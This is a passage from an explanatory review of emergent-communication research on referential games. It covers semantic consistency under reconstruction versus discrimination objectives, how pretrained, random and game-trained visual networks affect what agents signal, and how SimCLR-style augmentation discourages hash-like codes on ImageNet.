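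They proved that in the reconstruction game, a sender that is optimal for its receiver has this property if the receiver meets two conditions. The receiver's output must not change too quickly as the message changes, and its worst error must be at most a quarter of the average error from always giving the best constant answer. If two inputs have similar messages, their reconstructions are close to each other, and each input is close to its own reconstruction because the errors are small, so the inputs can't be far apart. In the discrimination game, the example with opposite numbers meets both conditions but lacks the property.

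### What trained agents did

Optimal protocols may differ from those that networks learn, so Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on two collections of simple images. Shapes contains coloured objects in random positions, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allows 10,000 different messages. At test time, the agents had to find the target among 41 candidates. Agents trained on reconstruction chose the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction.

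The researchers measured the variance among images with the same message, using vectors from an image network instead of raw pixels. As a baseline, they shuffled the images among messages while keeping each group the same size. In a third version of the game, tested only on MNIST, the training distractors always showed a different digit from the target.

| Images and training | Accuracy | Messages used | Variance within messages | Variance after shuffling |
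|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 32% | 307 | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62% | 252 | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 88% | 2,524 | 372 | 1,030 |
| MNIST, discrimination | 79% | 402 | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| MNIST, discrimination with other digits | 87% | 287 | 1,382 | 1,822 |

Reconstruction reduced the variance by 48% on Shapes and 64% on MNIST relative to the shuffled baseline, compared with 18% and 31% for ordinary discrimination. On Shapes, the discrimination agents were about twice as accurate even though their messages were less consistent, so greater accuracy did not come with more meaningful messages.

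Ben Zion and colleagues also tested how well messages about MNIST images predicted the digit. Messages from agents trained on reconstruction predicted it almost perfectly, even though the training used no labels. Messages from agents trained on ordinary discrimination did much worse. Excluding distractors with the same digit gave the largest improvement over the shuffled baseline. On Shapes, reconstruction had a smaller advantage.

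These results only partly support the theory. Discrimination training still produced groups of inputs that were more alike than expected by chance, even though the objective doesn't require it. One likely reason is that real networks are less flexible than the theory's receivers and tend to treat similar inputs similarly. The agents also used fewer messages under discrimination than under reconstruction, whereas the theory favours using as many as possible. A separate test of spatial meaningfulness was inconclusive, with reconstruction slightly better on Shapes and discrimination slightly better on MNIST.

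### How far this explains success on noise

Ben Zion and colleagues offered their theorems as an explanation for the 2018 noise result. If an optimal protocol can group inputs arbitrarily, agents can score highly on photographs without finding anything meaningful, and it is less strange that they can communicate about noise.

This explains why the reward didn't prevent such protocols, but it doesn't imply that they would work on noise. A sender that had memorised an arbitrary code for every training photograph could be optimal and still fail on inputs it had never seen. To succeed on noise, both agents must also compute their messages from the input in a way that also works on new inputs, as a weighted sum does. The theorems also concern senders that see only the target, while the 2018 senders saw both images, which makes it even easier to win without concepts.

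### What the advantage of reconstruction depends on

The theorem that every optimal reconstruction protocol is semantically consistent assumes that the receiver can compute any function of the message and that training reaches an optimum, which is hard to guarantee with discrete messages. The contrast with discrimination applies to distractors drawn independently of the target. Choosing them differently can change which protocols are best, as the MNIST experiment suggests.

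The most important assumption for object concepts is that distance between inputs reflects meaning. With raw pixels, a white dog on snow may be closer to a white car on snow than to a black dog on grass. A sender that reports only whether a picture is bright or dark would be semantically consistent under that measure, since the pixels of two bright pictures tend to be more alike than those of two random pictures. Reconstruction could then reward messages about the low-level features that the designers wanted to avoid. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that vectors from a pretrained network may measure distance better.

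Denamganaï identified another limit while studying systems that describe a language model's internal activity in English and then reconstruct the activity from the description. If the sender consistently replaces each message with a different one and the receiver reverses the replacement, every reconstruction score stays the same, even though a person who reads the messages at face value could be completely misled. Reconstruction can reward agents for grouping similar things together, but it can't ensure that outsiders would understand the word for each group.

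### Ambiguity and the receiver's mistakes

So far the calculations have mostly assumed a receiver that already knows the sender's code. In practice the two learn together, and Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separated the effects of the two agents. They proved that the loss always splits into two parts:

loss = information part + co-adaptation part

The *information part* is the loss that even the best possible receiver would have, because some messages are ambiguous. The *co-adaptation part* is the extra loss that arises when the actual receiver does worse than the best one. Suppose there are two equally likely pictures and the loss is −ln *R*. If both pictures get the same symbol, the best receiver can only guess, and the information part is ln 2, or about 0.69. If each picture gets its own symbol but the receiver gives the right picture a probability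 of only 0.8, the information part is zero and the co-adaptation part is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

The split also holds for discrimination games. A perfect hash would reduce the information part to zero, so that part does not favour concepts. The co-adaptation part rewards the sender for using a code its receiver can interpret. This might favour concepts if they were easier to learn than the alternatives, but a weighted sum is also easy for a neural network to learn.

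Rita and colleagues tested the effect of the receiver's learning using artificial objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values. They trained the agents on 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information part soon fell to nearly zero for both training and new objects, but the co-adaptation part kept falling on the training objects while it rose on new ones. The receiver was *overfitting*, or adapting to peculiarities of the training set, and the sender was adapting to that receiver in turn.

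To prevent this, they restarted the receiver after every update to the sender and stopped training it before it overfit. A newly trained receiver's accuracy at recovering the attributes of unseen objects rose from 0.58 to 0.95. The messages also became more systematic, with similar objects getting more similar messages. Much of the poor structure in earlier protocols may therefore have come from how the agents were trained rather than from the game itself.

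They then tried the method on discrimination games with photographs. When agents trained on 1% of the pictures, the score on new pictures rose from 0.39 to 0.69 for celebrity faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 for ImageNet. With all the training pictures, both scores were already at least 0.94 and rose by 0.02 or 0.03. Unlike with the artificial objects, better scores on photographs didn't come with more systematic messages. A higher score on new photographs also doesn't show whether the agents use concepts, because a weighted sum applies to unseen pictures too.

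## How the visual network affects what agents signal

The 2018 agents got their input from VGG, a visual network trained on human labels, and they could still communicate about noise. Other agents with the same kind of input seemed to do better, sending messages that followed object categories. Those categories could have come from the game or from the labels used to train the visual network. To separate these two explanations, researchers replaced the visual network and kept the rest of the game the same.

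### Messages that seemed to name animals

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) introduced the game that prompted this test. The sender sees only the target, a photograph from the COCO collection, and the receiver has to find it among 127 distractors. Both agents work from VGG's 4,096-number vectors. A message can contain up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the agents write and read it with LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time.

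As in the earlier games, the receiver scores each candidate by a dot product. Training minimises

Σ max(0, 1 − *s*(target) + *s*(distractor))

where *s* is the score and the sum runs over all 127 distractors. A distractor stops adding to the loss once the target's score exceeds its own by at least 1.

Havrylov and Titov trained the agents with the "straight-through" variant of Gumbel-Softmax. The receiver gets discrete symbols even during training, which uses the blend of symbols only to calculate weight updates. When the receiver got the blends themselves during training, the sender could pass extra information through the exact share of each symbol, and success fell by up to 20% once discrete symbols replaced the blends at test time.

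The agents picked the right photograph 95.65% of the time. A receiver trained on human-written captions was right about 53% of the time, so the agents' code was much better than ordinary descriptions for identifying a picture.

To see what the messages meant, Havrylov and Titov took a random photograph of an animal, generated its message and looked for other photographs whose messages began with the same symbols. Messages beginning with symbol 5747 were used for photographs of animals, and those beginning with 5747, 5747, 7125 for a particular type of bear. When 5747 was in third place, the photographs didn't match any obvious category. Havrylov and Titov concluded that the agents had developed a hierarchical code in which word order mattered. But they inspected only a small sample of messages, and VGG had already learned to tell many kinds of animal apart.

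### Measuring how close a protocol is to a hash

Mihai and Hare studied how much of this came from VGG, first in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) and then in an expanded study, *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021). They kept the 127 distractors but replaced COCO with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, because the original game needed four graphics processors. Messages could have up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, one of which marked the end. This allowed more than nine billion messages, so the sender could easily give every picture its own hash code.

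The receiver's scores put all 128 candidates in order. On average, 13.7 of them, including the target, belong to the target's class. Mihai and Hare counted how many of these were in the receiver's top five and also calculated their average rank. Two extremes show how to read the numbers:

- A protocol that fully captures the class and still finds the right image puts all the pictures of that class first. The top five then contains 5 of them, and their mean rank is (1 + 13.7)/2 = 7.35.
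- An ideal hash puts the target first and orders the rest without regard to class. The other 12.7 pictures of the class fall evenly across places 2 to 128, with an average of 65, so the mean class rank is (1 + 12.7 × 65)/13.7, or about 60.

Mihai and Hare put the ideal hash's top-five count at about 1, which includes only the target. One in ten distractors shares the target's class, so the other four places add an average of 0.4 by chance, making 1.4 a better baseline.

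They then compared three versions of the visual network. One had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, one kept its random starting weights, and one started from random weights and learned from the game along with the agents. The 2021 results are averages over seven runs.

| Visual network | Success | Class images in top five | Mean class rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then frozen | 90% | 1.86 | 46 |
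| Random and frozen | 93% | 1.69 | 52 |
| Trained in the game | 94% | 1.50 | 57 |
| Ideal hash (calculated) | 100% | 1.4 | 60 |
| Full class and right image (calculated) | 100% | 5 | 7.35 |

The most successful agents used the least semantic signals. The differences in success are small, though, given that scores varied by two or three percentage points between runs. In the 2019 version, which used a single trained model for each condition, the random network scored 95%, the game-trained network 89%, and the pretrained network 88%. The order of the class ranks is more reliable because it was the same in both versions.

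Pretraining the visual network on labels brought the protocol closer to object classes, but only about a quarter of the way from an ideal hash to full class information. The game-trained network brought it about 6% of the way, less than the random network did. Learning from the game therefore seems to have removed some of the class information that an untrained network provides. This resembles the 2018 result, in which training reduced the similarity between pictures of the same concept.

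The class ranks depend on the receiver's image vectors as well as the messages. If the visual network gives cars similar vectors, a message that leads the receiver to one car will also raise the scores of other cars, even if the sender computed the message as an arbitrary fingerprint. This effect could account for some of the pretrained network's advantage and, as with the purity scores, might explain part of what Havrylov and Titov saw.

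### Why an untrained network is enough

Agents can do well even with an untrained visual network, which may seem strange. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) studies a simpler case. A convolutional network, such as VGG, moves a small grid of weights called a filter across the image and records its response at each position. A pooling layer then combines neighbouring responses, which in this study means squaring them and adding them up.

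For almost any filter, a pattern of regular stripes provably produces close to the strongest possible response. The strongest frequency in the filter determines the width and direction of the stripes, but their position doesn't matter. Random filters therefore work as rough texture detectors that tolerate small shifts in the image.

Saxe and colleagues trained a linear classifier on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing is right 10% of the time. Its accuracy was 28.2% with raw pixels, 53.2% with features from the best network with random weights, and 59.5% with features from the best trained network, so most of the improvement over pixels came from the architecture.

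These networks had only one layer of filters, and random weights are much worse for recognition in deeper networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that classification on ImageNet fell to near chance when the first three or more layers were random. VGG has more than three layers. But agents in a referential game only need to tell one picture from the other candidates, and a deep random network keeps plenty of information for that.

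In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) reconstructed photographs better from a version of VGG with random weights than from a trained VGG. They recorded the network's response to a photograph, then started from an image of noise and adjusted its pixels until the network responded in the same way. From the trained network's last pooling layer, they could rarely recover even the outlines of objects, but the random network still gave recognisable pictures.

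A network trained to classify can discard the details that distinguish one photograph of a dog from another, but a hash depends on those details. This may be why agents with the pretrained network succeeded slightly less often in Mihai and Hare's game.

Theory also explains why random networks keep so much detail. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) proved in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that networks with normally distributed random weights roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Two clearly different pictures should therefore still have different vectors after several layers. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes their further suggestion that such networks are good for classification, but a hash only requires that the distances be preserved.

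Random networks do not contain a weaker form of the object features found in trained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined untrained versions of 79 architectures. They shared some structure, but it differed strongly from what trained networks learn.

In *On the Pitfalls of Visual Learning in Referential Games*, Verma (2022) also found that agents could communicate successfully with features from a randomly initialised network, and that they did not use high-level features effectively. Verma then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, and found that the agents often relied on regions unrelated to the objects.

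Unlike Mihai and Hare's class ranks, this evidence concerns where in the picture the information comes from. It doesn't rule out every link to objects, since a background can indicate which object is in front of it. Verma also found that training agents in a population could push them towards high-level features, so the visual network doesn't completely determine what they communicate about.

### What the network makes easy to signal

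Pretrained and random networks differ in many ways. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) made a more controlled change in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*. They used computer-generated pictures of 64 kinds of object, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender's messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, so there were exactly 64 possible messages. The receiver chose among three candidates.

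All the visual networks learned to classify the 64 classes of object, but the researchers adjusted the training labels to make one attribute more prominent. Normally, the label for a tiny red cylinder puts its full weight on that class. To emphasise colour, they moved 60% of the weight to the other 15 classes of red object, which taught the network to give red objects similar vectors. They did the same for size and shape. Every network still classified more than 97% of test pictures correctly.

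Ohmer and colleagues then froze the networks, trained agents to play the game and measured how much the messages revealed about each attribute. Their score is

1 − *H*(*A* | *M*)/*H*(*A*)

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about an attribute and *H*(*A* | *M*) is the uncertainty that remains once the message is known. A score of 0 means that the message gives no information about the attribute, and 1 means that it gives the attribute exactly. The average was 0.868 for the emphasised attribute and 0.468 for the other two. The agents' success on test pictures was between 91% and 94% in all three cases, compared with 33% by chance, so someone who knew only the success rates couldn't have told which attribute the messages mainly described. Changing only the sender's network had a similar effect to changing both.

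Without any adjustment, the visual network's vectors already reflected colour more than size or shape. The RSA score between the vectors and the objects' colours was 0.63, compared with 0.10 for size and 0.06 for shape. Ohmer and colleagues suggested this may be because the network receives colour values directly as input but has to compute shape from many pixels.

Lazaridou and colleagues had found a similar preference in their 2018 study, where the agents' visual networks started from random weights and learned only from the game's reward. Each picture was a computer-generated scene with a single object in one of eight colours and five shapes. The position of the object and the colour of the floor varied. They trained agents on four versions of the game:

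| Game | Candidates | Success in training | Different messages | Main content of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both agents see the same picture of the target | 20 | 93.7% | 1,068 | Position of the object |
| B: as A, with one distractor | 2 | 93.2% | 13 | No clear attribute |
| C: as B, but the target object is in a different place for each agent | 2 | 86.0% | 8 | Colour |
| D: as C, with five colours and five shapes in equal numbers | 2 | 90.4% | 5 | Colour |

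In game A, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end its vertical position. People can understand this code and often mention location themselves when they play such games. But position doesn't tell the receiver what the object is, and it was useful only because both agents saw the object in the same place. Lazaridou and colleagues observed that small changes to the game barely affected success but could completely change the content of the messages.

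In Game D, the reward had little to do with the agents' choice of colour. By the formula for hash codes, naming one of five equally common colours should win 90% of rounds with two candidates, which is almost exactly what the agents scored. Naming one of five equally common shapes would do just as well. The agents therefore probably preferred colour because their visual networks could represent it easily.

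The researchers checked this by training linear classifiers on the sender's image vectors from game D. The classifiers identified the object's colour 82% of the time but its shape only 47%. They also identified its position 89% of the time, although position was useless in that game. A visual network can therefore contain information that the agents never use in their messages.

### Changing the pictures

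Mihai and Hare next tried to make hashing harder by *data augmentation*, which means altering the pictures at random. First they altered only the sender's picture, by adding random noise, rotating it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or both. Then they altered the sender's and the receiver's pictures independently, with random cropping, flipping and colour changes. This combination came from SimCLR, a method for training visual networks without labels.

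Each cell gives success, followed by the mean class rank. Lower ranks indicate more class information.

| Change to the pictures | Pretrained network | Random network | Game-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 46 | 93%, 52 | 94%, 57 |
| Noise for the sender | 89%, 46 | 94%, 52 | 94%, 57 |
| Rotation for the sender | 80%, 43 | 80%, 51 | 92%, 56 |
| Noise and rotation for the sender | 76%, 43 | 67%, 51 | 90%, 56 |
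| Independent changes for both agents | 48%, 38 | 42%, 48 | 72%, 42 |

Noise had almost no effect on either measure. In the 2019 version, success rose by up to five points with noise, probably because of variation between single runs. A hash can easily tolerate noise, because random changes to many pixels largely cancel out in a sum or average over them.

Rotation helped slightly, mostly with the pretrained network, where it also lowered success by ten points. A quarter turn moves every part of the picture but leaves properties such as overall colour intact, so the agents could still base a code on those. Mihai and Hare also pointed out that if only the sender's picture changes, the sender might learn to undo the change.

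Independent changes had a much larger effect, especially on the game-trained network. Its mean class rank improved from 57 to 42, which was better than the pretrained network had achieved on unaltered pictures, even though the game-trained network had never received a label. But its success fell from 94% to 72%. Part of the fall is unavoidable because the two agents no longer see the same picture, and a crop may remove the detail the other agent relies on. The target was still in the receiver's top five 98% of the time. Dessì and colleagues later used augmentation in a larger game with ImageNet photographs.

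The random network gained less than the game-trained one, and its success fell to 42%. Because its weights are frozen, it can't learn to ignore properties that cropping and recolouring make unreliable, whereas a network trained in the game can.

### Adding a second task

Another way to discourage hashing is to give the agents a task that hashes don't help with. Mihai and Hare had one agent guess how far the sender's picture had been rotated. Earlier work had trained visual networks on the same task, on the reasoning that a network has to recognise an object to know which way up it should be. A small extra network made the guess, and training minimised the game's loss plus half the loss from guessing the rotation.

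In this 2021 comparison, all the visual networks learned from the game, and the sender's pictures had both noise and rotation.

| Second task | Success | Class images in top five | Mean class rank | Correct rotation guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.58 | 56 | – |
| Receiver guesses | 58% | 1.85 | 49 | 80% |
| Sender guesses | 72% | 2.05 | 43 | 83% |

When the sender guessed, the mean class rank improved by 13 places, but success fell by 18 points. When the receiver guessed, the rank improved less and success fell further. One likely reason is that the receiver never sees the rotated picture, so the message has to convey the picture's orientation as well as identify the target.

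Mihai and Hare found these agents hard to train because the two tasks needed different features from the visual network. The game favours features that work as a hash, while guessing the rotation needs features with more structure. They suspected that, when the maximum message length is fixed, making messages more meaningful might reduce the agents' success.

But success and class information sometimes improved together. In a last set of experiments, Mihai and Hare pretrained the visual network with SimCLR, then repeated the version of the game in which the sender guesses the rotation. When the visual network kept learning during the game, success rose from 72% to 84% and the mean class rank improved from 43 to 40. When they froze it, success was 80% and the mean class rank was 40. Pretraining can therefore make the messages more closely related to object classes, even without class labels.

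The best mean class rank in the study was 37, from a visual network that learned entirely from the game. Both agents' pictures were changed independently, and the sender also had to guess the rotation. Success in the game fell to 53%, and the rank was still closer to what an ideal hash would give than to what full class information would give.

Even so, the target was in the receiver's top five 92% of the time, compared with the 36% expected if messages conveyed only its class, so the messages must have carried other information about the picture. Mihai and Hare couldn't tell whether this information was something people would recognise, such as an object's colour or pose, or a hash that had become robust to cropping and recolouring. They thought answering this would require pictures with much more detailed labels for objects and their attributes.

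## Giving the two agents different views of the same image

Mihai and Hare's results suggested that changing each agent's picture separately discourages hashing, but their pictures were tiny and the agents succeeded much less often with the changes. Dessì and colleagues tested the same idea on more than a million ImageNet photographs, with visual networks that learned only from the game. They also trained matching agents without the changes, which makes the effect much easier to see.

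### How altered copies break a low-level code

Suppose the sender's message gives the brightness of the top left pixel. If both agents see the same photograph of a dog, the receiver can check that pixel in every candidate and has a good chance of finding the target. But if the sender sees a darkened close-up of the dog's head and the receiver sees a blurred, greyscale view of the whole dog, the two corner pixels are barely related, and the message is little help, while one that meant "dog" would still work.

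A code that draws on the whole picture is harder to disrupt, but can still fail. Suppose each of the 11 weighted sums in the earlier hash has a correlation of 0.95 between the two copies. The formula for the different-image game then gives about 90% agreement on whether any one sum is high or low, but only 31% agreement on all 11 if the sums are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the agents agree on all 11 about 1% of the time. A receiver could still choose the candidate with the closest code, so success may not fall this far. Even so, the agents now do better with features that cropping and recolouring don't change.

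The different-image game had the same purpose, but Dessì and colleagues point out that it needs human labels to find two pictures of the same concept. A program can alter any photograph without labels. The drawback is that two altered copies of one dog photograph have far more in common than photographs of two different dogs, including the dog's pose and the lawn it is standing on.

### SimCLR and its likeness to the game

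Dessì and colleagues took their alterations from SimCLR, the label-free training method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The program crops the picture to a random part covering 8% to 100% of its area, resizes it to a standard size and flips it left to right half the time. It then shifts the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of 80% of copies, turns 20% grey and blurs half. At least one of two copies is therefore grey 36% of the time.

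SimCLR makes two altered copies of every picture in a batch, and a network converts each copy into a vector *z*. For copies *i* and *j* of the same picture, training minimises

−ln [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a temperature and the sum runs over every copy in the batch except *i*. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for copy *i* out of all the others.

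This is close to a referential game in which copy *i* is the sender's view and the other copies are the receiver's candidates. The receiver in Dessì and colleagues' game uses nearly the same formula, with a vector for the sender's symbol in place of *z*ᵢ. The temperature is 0.1, so if the symbol's similarity is 0.8 to the target and 0.2 to each of 127 distractors, the receiver gives the target a probability of 76%.

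SimCLR, however, doesn't use symbols. It uses the same network to turn both copies into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and compares them directly. SimCLR needs the alterations because identical copies would produce identical vectors whatever the network had learned. A referential game can work without them because the sender still has to fit the picture into one symbol. Dessì and colleagues guessed that the alterations would help anyway, by making low-level strategies harder to use.

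### Low-level features that survive

Some low-level features still identify a picture after these changes. Chen and colleagues found that with only one kind of alteration, a network could match copies almost perfectly and still learn poor features. For cropping, they suspected colour was the reason, because different crops of one photograph have similar colour histograms, which count how many pixels take each value, and these are enough to tell photographs apart. They therefore combined cropping with recolouring, and stronger recolouring gave better features.

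Texture is harder to remove, because a crop of an elephant may lose its outline but usually keeps some wrinkled skin. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that random cropping makes image classifiers rely more on texture, while colour distortion and blur make them rely less on it. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. SimCLR networks based 58% to 61% of their decisions on texture, about the same share as one of the classifiers trained on labels.

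Cropping also often leaves some of the background, since a crop of a bird in a tree will probably include some branches. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that altering backgrounds during training made every label-free method in the study rely more on shape. This suggests that the usual alterations leave backgrounds available as a cue.

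Altering the copies doesn't even eliminate colour as a cue. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) concludes that networks trained by matching copies rely more on colour, and contain less information about shape, than networks trained on labels. The background study found that most label-free methods relied on shape more than its supervised baseline did, so the comparison with supervised networks is unsettled. Either way, agents given altered copies could still win most rounds by communicating about texture, background or a bright patch in a dark scene.

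### Training two networks from scratch

Each agent in the 2021 study had a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, that started from random weights. The training set contained 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, but the agents never received the labels. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors. Dessì and colleagues allowed more than twice as many symbols as categories so that the vocabulary size wouldn't indicate how many categories there were.

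They trained four pairs of agents, with or without augmentation and with separate or shared visual networks. As a baseline, they also had a trained SimCLR network play, using the position of the largest number in one of its layers as its symbol.

They tested all of them on about 50,000 new photographs from the training categories and on a second set from 80 other categories, such as eucalyptus, yellowtail and drawer. For the noise test, they drew every pixel of 49,152 images from a standard normal distribution. These images went through the visual network, which the 2018 noise vectors had bypassed. The table also includes a test on altered photographs from the *Appendix to Interpretable agent communication from scratch*. In the other tests, both agents saw the same unaltered images. Chance is 0.8% in every test.

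| Agents | Photographs | New categories | Altered photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, separate networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 1.9% | 43.4% |
| No augmentation, shared network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.9% | 84.7% |
| Augmentation, separate networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 65.6% | 0.8% |
| Augmentation, shared network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| SimCLR baseline | 56.9% | 47.4% | 42.9% | 0.8% |

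Augmentation lowered the agents' success by about ten points on familiar categories and about 19 on new ones (the first two columns). But it also stopped them from communicating about noise, where their success fell exactly to chance. Agents trained without augmentation could communicate about noise, and those with a shared network lost only eight points when noise replaced photographs.

Sharing a network probably helped with noise because it makes both agents compute the same features from any input. Agents with separate networks only have to agree on photographs, and their agreement may not extend to noise.

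Agents trained without augmentation did almost as well on new categories as on those they had trained on, as one would expect from a code that has little to do with categories. Agents trained with augmentation did eight to ten points worse on the new categories.

The altered photographs are perhaps a more telling test than the noise. Dessì and colleagues retrained a version of the informed sender for this larger game without any augmentation, and it also stayed at chance on noise, so chance performance on noise can have several causes. A person can usually still recognise the object in a cropped and recoloured photograph, but the accuracy of the agents trained without augmentation fell from over 90% to 1% or 2%. Some of this drop could be because such pictures were new to them, but agents that named objects would hardly have dropped to chance.

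Dessì and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds for the augmented agents with separate networks. Success on photographs stayed between 81.1% and 81.6%, and on noise it never exceeded 1.0%. They ran the other pairs only once to limit the computation needed. The gaps in the table are so large that having only one run probably doesn't matter much, except perhaps for the 43.4%.

### Measuring agreement with categories

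Dessì and colleagues used two measures to compare the sender's symbols with ImageNet's labels, since they did not treat chance performance on noise as proof that the symbols meant anything to people.

*Normalised mutual information*, or nMI, is

nMI = *I*(*L*; *S*) / ((*H*(*L*) + *H*(*S*))/2)

Here *H*(*L*) is the uncertainty about a picture's label, *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about its symbol, and *I*(*L*; *S*) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If there are four equally common categories, say cats, dogs, cars and lorries, the uncertainty about the label is 2 bits.

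| Sender's symbols | *I*(*L*; *S*) | Average uncertainty | nMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each category | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One for animals, one for vehicles | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Two for each category | 2 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Four, used at random | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The second measure, *WordNet similarity*, gives partial credit when pictures that share a symbol belong to different but related categories. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, in which a dog is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal. If the shortest path between two categories has *d* steps, their similarity is 1/(1 + *d*), so identical categories score 1 and categories two steps apart score 0.33. The sender's score is the average over all pairs of pictures that share a symbol. Using one symbol for cats and dogs therefore lowers the score less than using one for cats and skyscrapers.

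These results are for the test photographs from the training categories. The k-means row comes from sorting SimCLR's features into 2,048 clusters and treating each cluster as a symbol.

| Agents | Symbols used | nMI | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, separate networks | 2,044 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| No augmentation, shared network | 2,048 | not significant | not significant |
| Augmentation, separate networks | 2,042 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
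| Augmentation, shared network | 2,046 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| SimCLR baseline | 1,489 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| SimCLR with k-means | 2,035 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

"Not significant" refers to a permutation test, which compares each score with the scores that arise by chance. The agents with a shared network and no augmentation had the highest success rate in the study, 92.8%, and used every available symbol, but their symbols were not significantly related to the categories. High success doesn't require such a relation, since an ideal hash with the same number of codes would have done even better.

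Augmentation brought both measures close to those for k-means, a method designed to form coherent groups. Dessì and colleagues found this impressive. But the nMI scores look better than they are, because random symbols wouldn't score zero here. With 50,000 photographs and 2,048 symbols, each symbol covers about 24 photographs, which can belong to at most 24 of the 1,000 categories. Knowing the symbol therefore narrows down the label even if the sender grouped the photographs at random. A sender that used all its symbols at random and about equally often would score roughly 0.51, and one that split every category neatly between two symbols would score about 0.95. The score of 0.58 is a real improvement but still much closer to the random score.

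The WordNet scores are also modest. An average of 0.18 could mean that pictures with the same symbol are typically four or five steps apart, or that a few are from the same category and most are further apart.

### What the visual networks learned

The visual networks improved much more than the symbols did. Dessì and colleagues froze the sender's network after training and fitted a linear classifier to its features. For agents trained with augmentation, the classifier identified the category of 59.0% of ImageNet photographs when the agents had separate networks and 60.2% when they shared one. Without augmentation, accuracy was below 5%. SimCLR's features reached 60.6%, and those of a network trained on labels reached 76.5%. On three other collections, the features of agents trained with augmentation came within two points of SimCLR's.

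So the same game, with the same reward, can produce a visual network with a lot of accessible information about objects or one with almost none. But much of the information in the augmented agents' networks did not appear in their messages, as in Lazaridou and colleagues' games with coloured shapes.

*SimSiam Naming Game* (Hoang, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap. Its agents also saw separately altered copies of each image, started from visual networks pretrained on ImageNet and sent ten symbols per message. When the agents had trained on a referential game, a linear classifier given only their messages identified the image's class 23% of the time for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 27% for 20 ImageNet classes.

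They then dropped the task of choosing between candidates. Each agent instead learned to match its own representation of the picture to what it inferred from its partner's message, and to send messages like its partner's. The classifier's accuracy rose to 59% and about 42%. A linear classifier can miss meanings that depend on combinations of symbols, so the low scores don't prove the information was absent, but they suggest that different views can't fully make up for an objective that only rewards telling pictures apart.

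Augmentation may also help little when the visual network can't change. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, the same alterations lowered the success of agents with identical frozen networks from 98.6% to 90.2% on familiar categories and from 94.8% to 61.2% on new ones. The researchers attribute the drop to pretraining, which had already taught the networks to ignore low-level details, and to the few trainable layers, which had little capacity to adapt to the altered pictures. These agents sent vectors instead of symbols, so the comparison with the 2021 study isn't exact.

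### Birds on branches and glowing objects

Dessì and colleagues examined what the symbols denoted by displaying random photographs for each of the nine symbols that the augmented sender with a separate network used most often. One symbol went with birds on branches, and others with dogs indoors, objects that glow in the dark, manufactured objects with simple flat shapes, and mammals in grass. The groups sometimes overlapped, since another symbol seemed to cover living things in grass more generally. The symbols for birds, glowing objects and flat manufactured objects had much the same meanings in photographs from the 80 new categories.

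People can understand these groups, which is a clear advance on the protocols that worked on noise. But the sample is small. The most common symbol covered 135 of the 50,000 photographs, so all nine together covered at most 2.4%. The rarer symbols may be harder to interpret.

The groups also differ from the categories the designers had in mind. ImageNet's labels are for kinds of object, whereas "birds on branches" includes many kinds of bird but excludes the same birds on water. The test set has 50 photographs per category, but the agents most often used a symbol for only about ten photographs. When Dessì and colleagues offered 4,096 symbols, the agents used 2,461 of them. With 1,024 symbols, close to the number of categories, success fell to 76.3%, and nMI also fell.

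The reward favours this kind of code and gives the agents no reason to separate the animal from its surroundings. "Dogs indoors" rules out more distractors than "dog" does, and it usually still applies after cropping and recolouring because both copies tend to show some of the room. Some of the symbols may therefore be less about objects than they appear. "Glowing objects" could simply mean a bright patch on a dark background. Another of the nine symbols also went with photographs of people, most of them with dark backgrounds.

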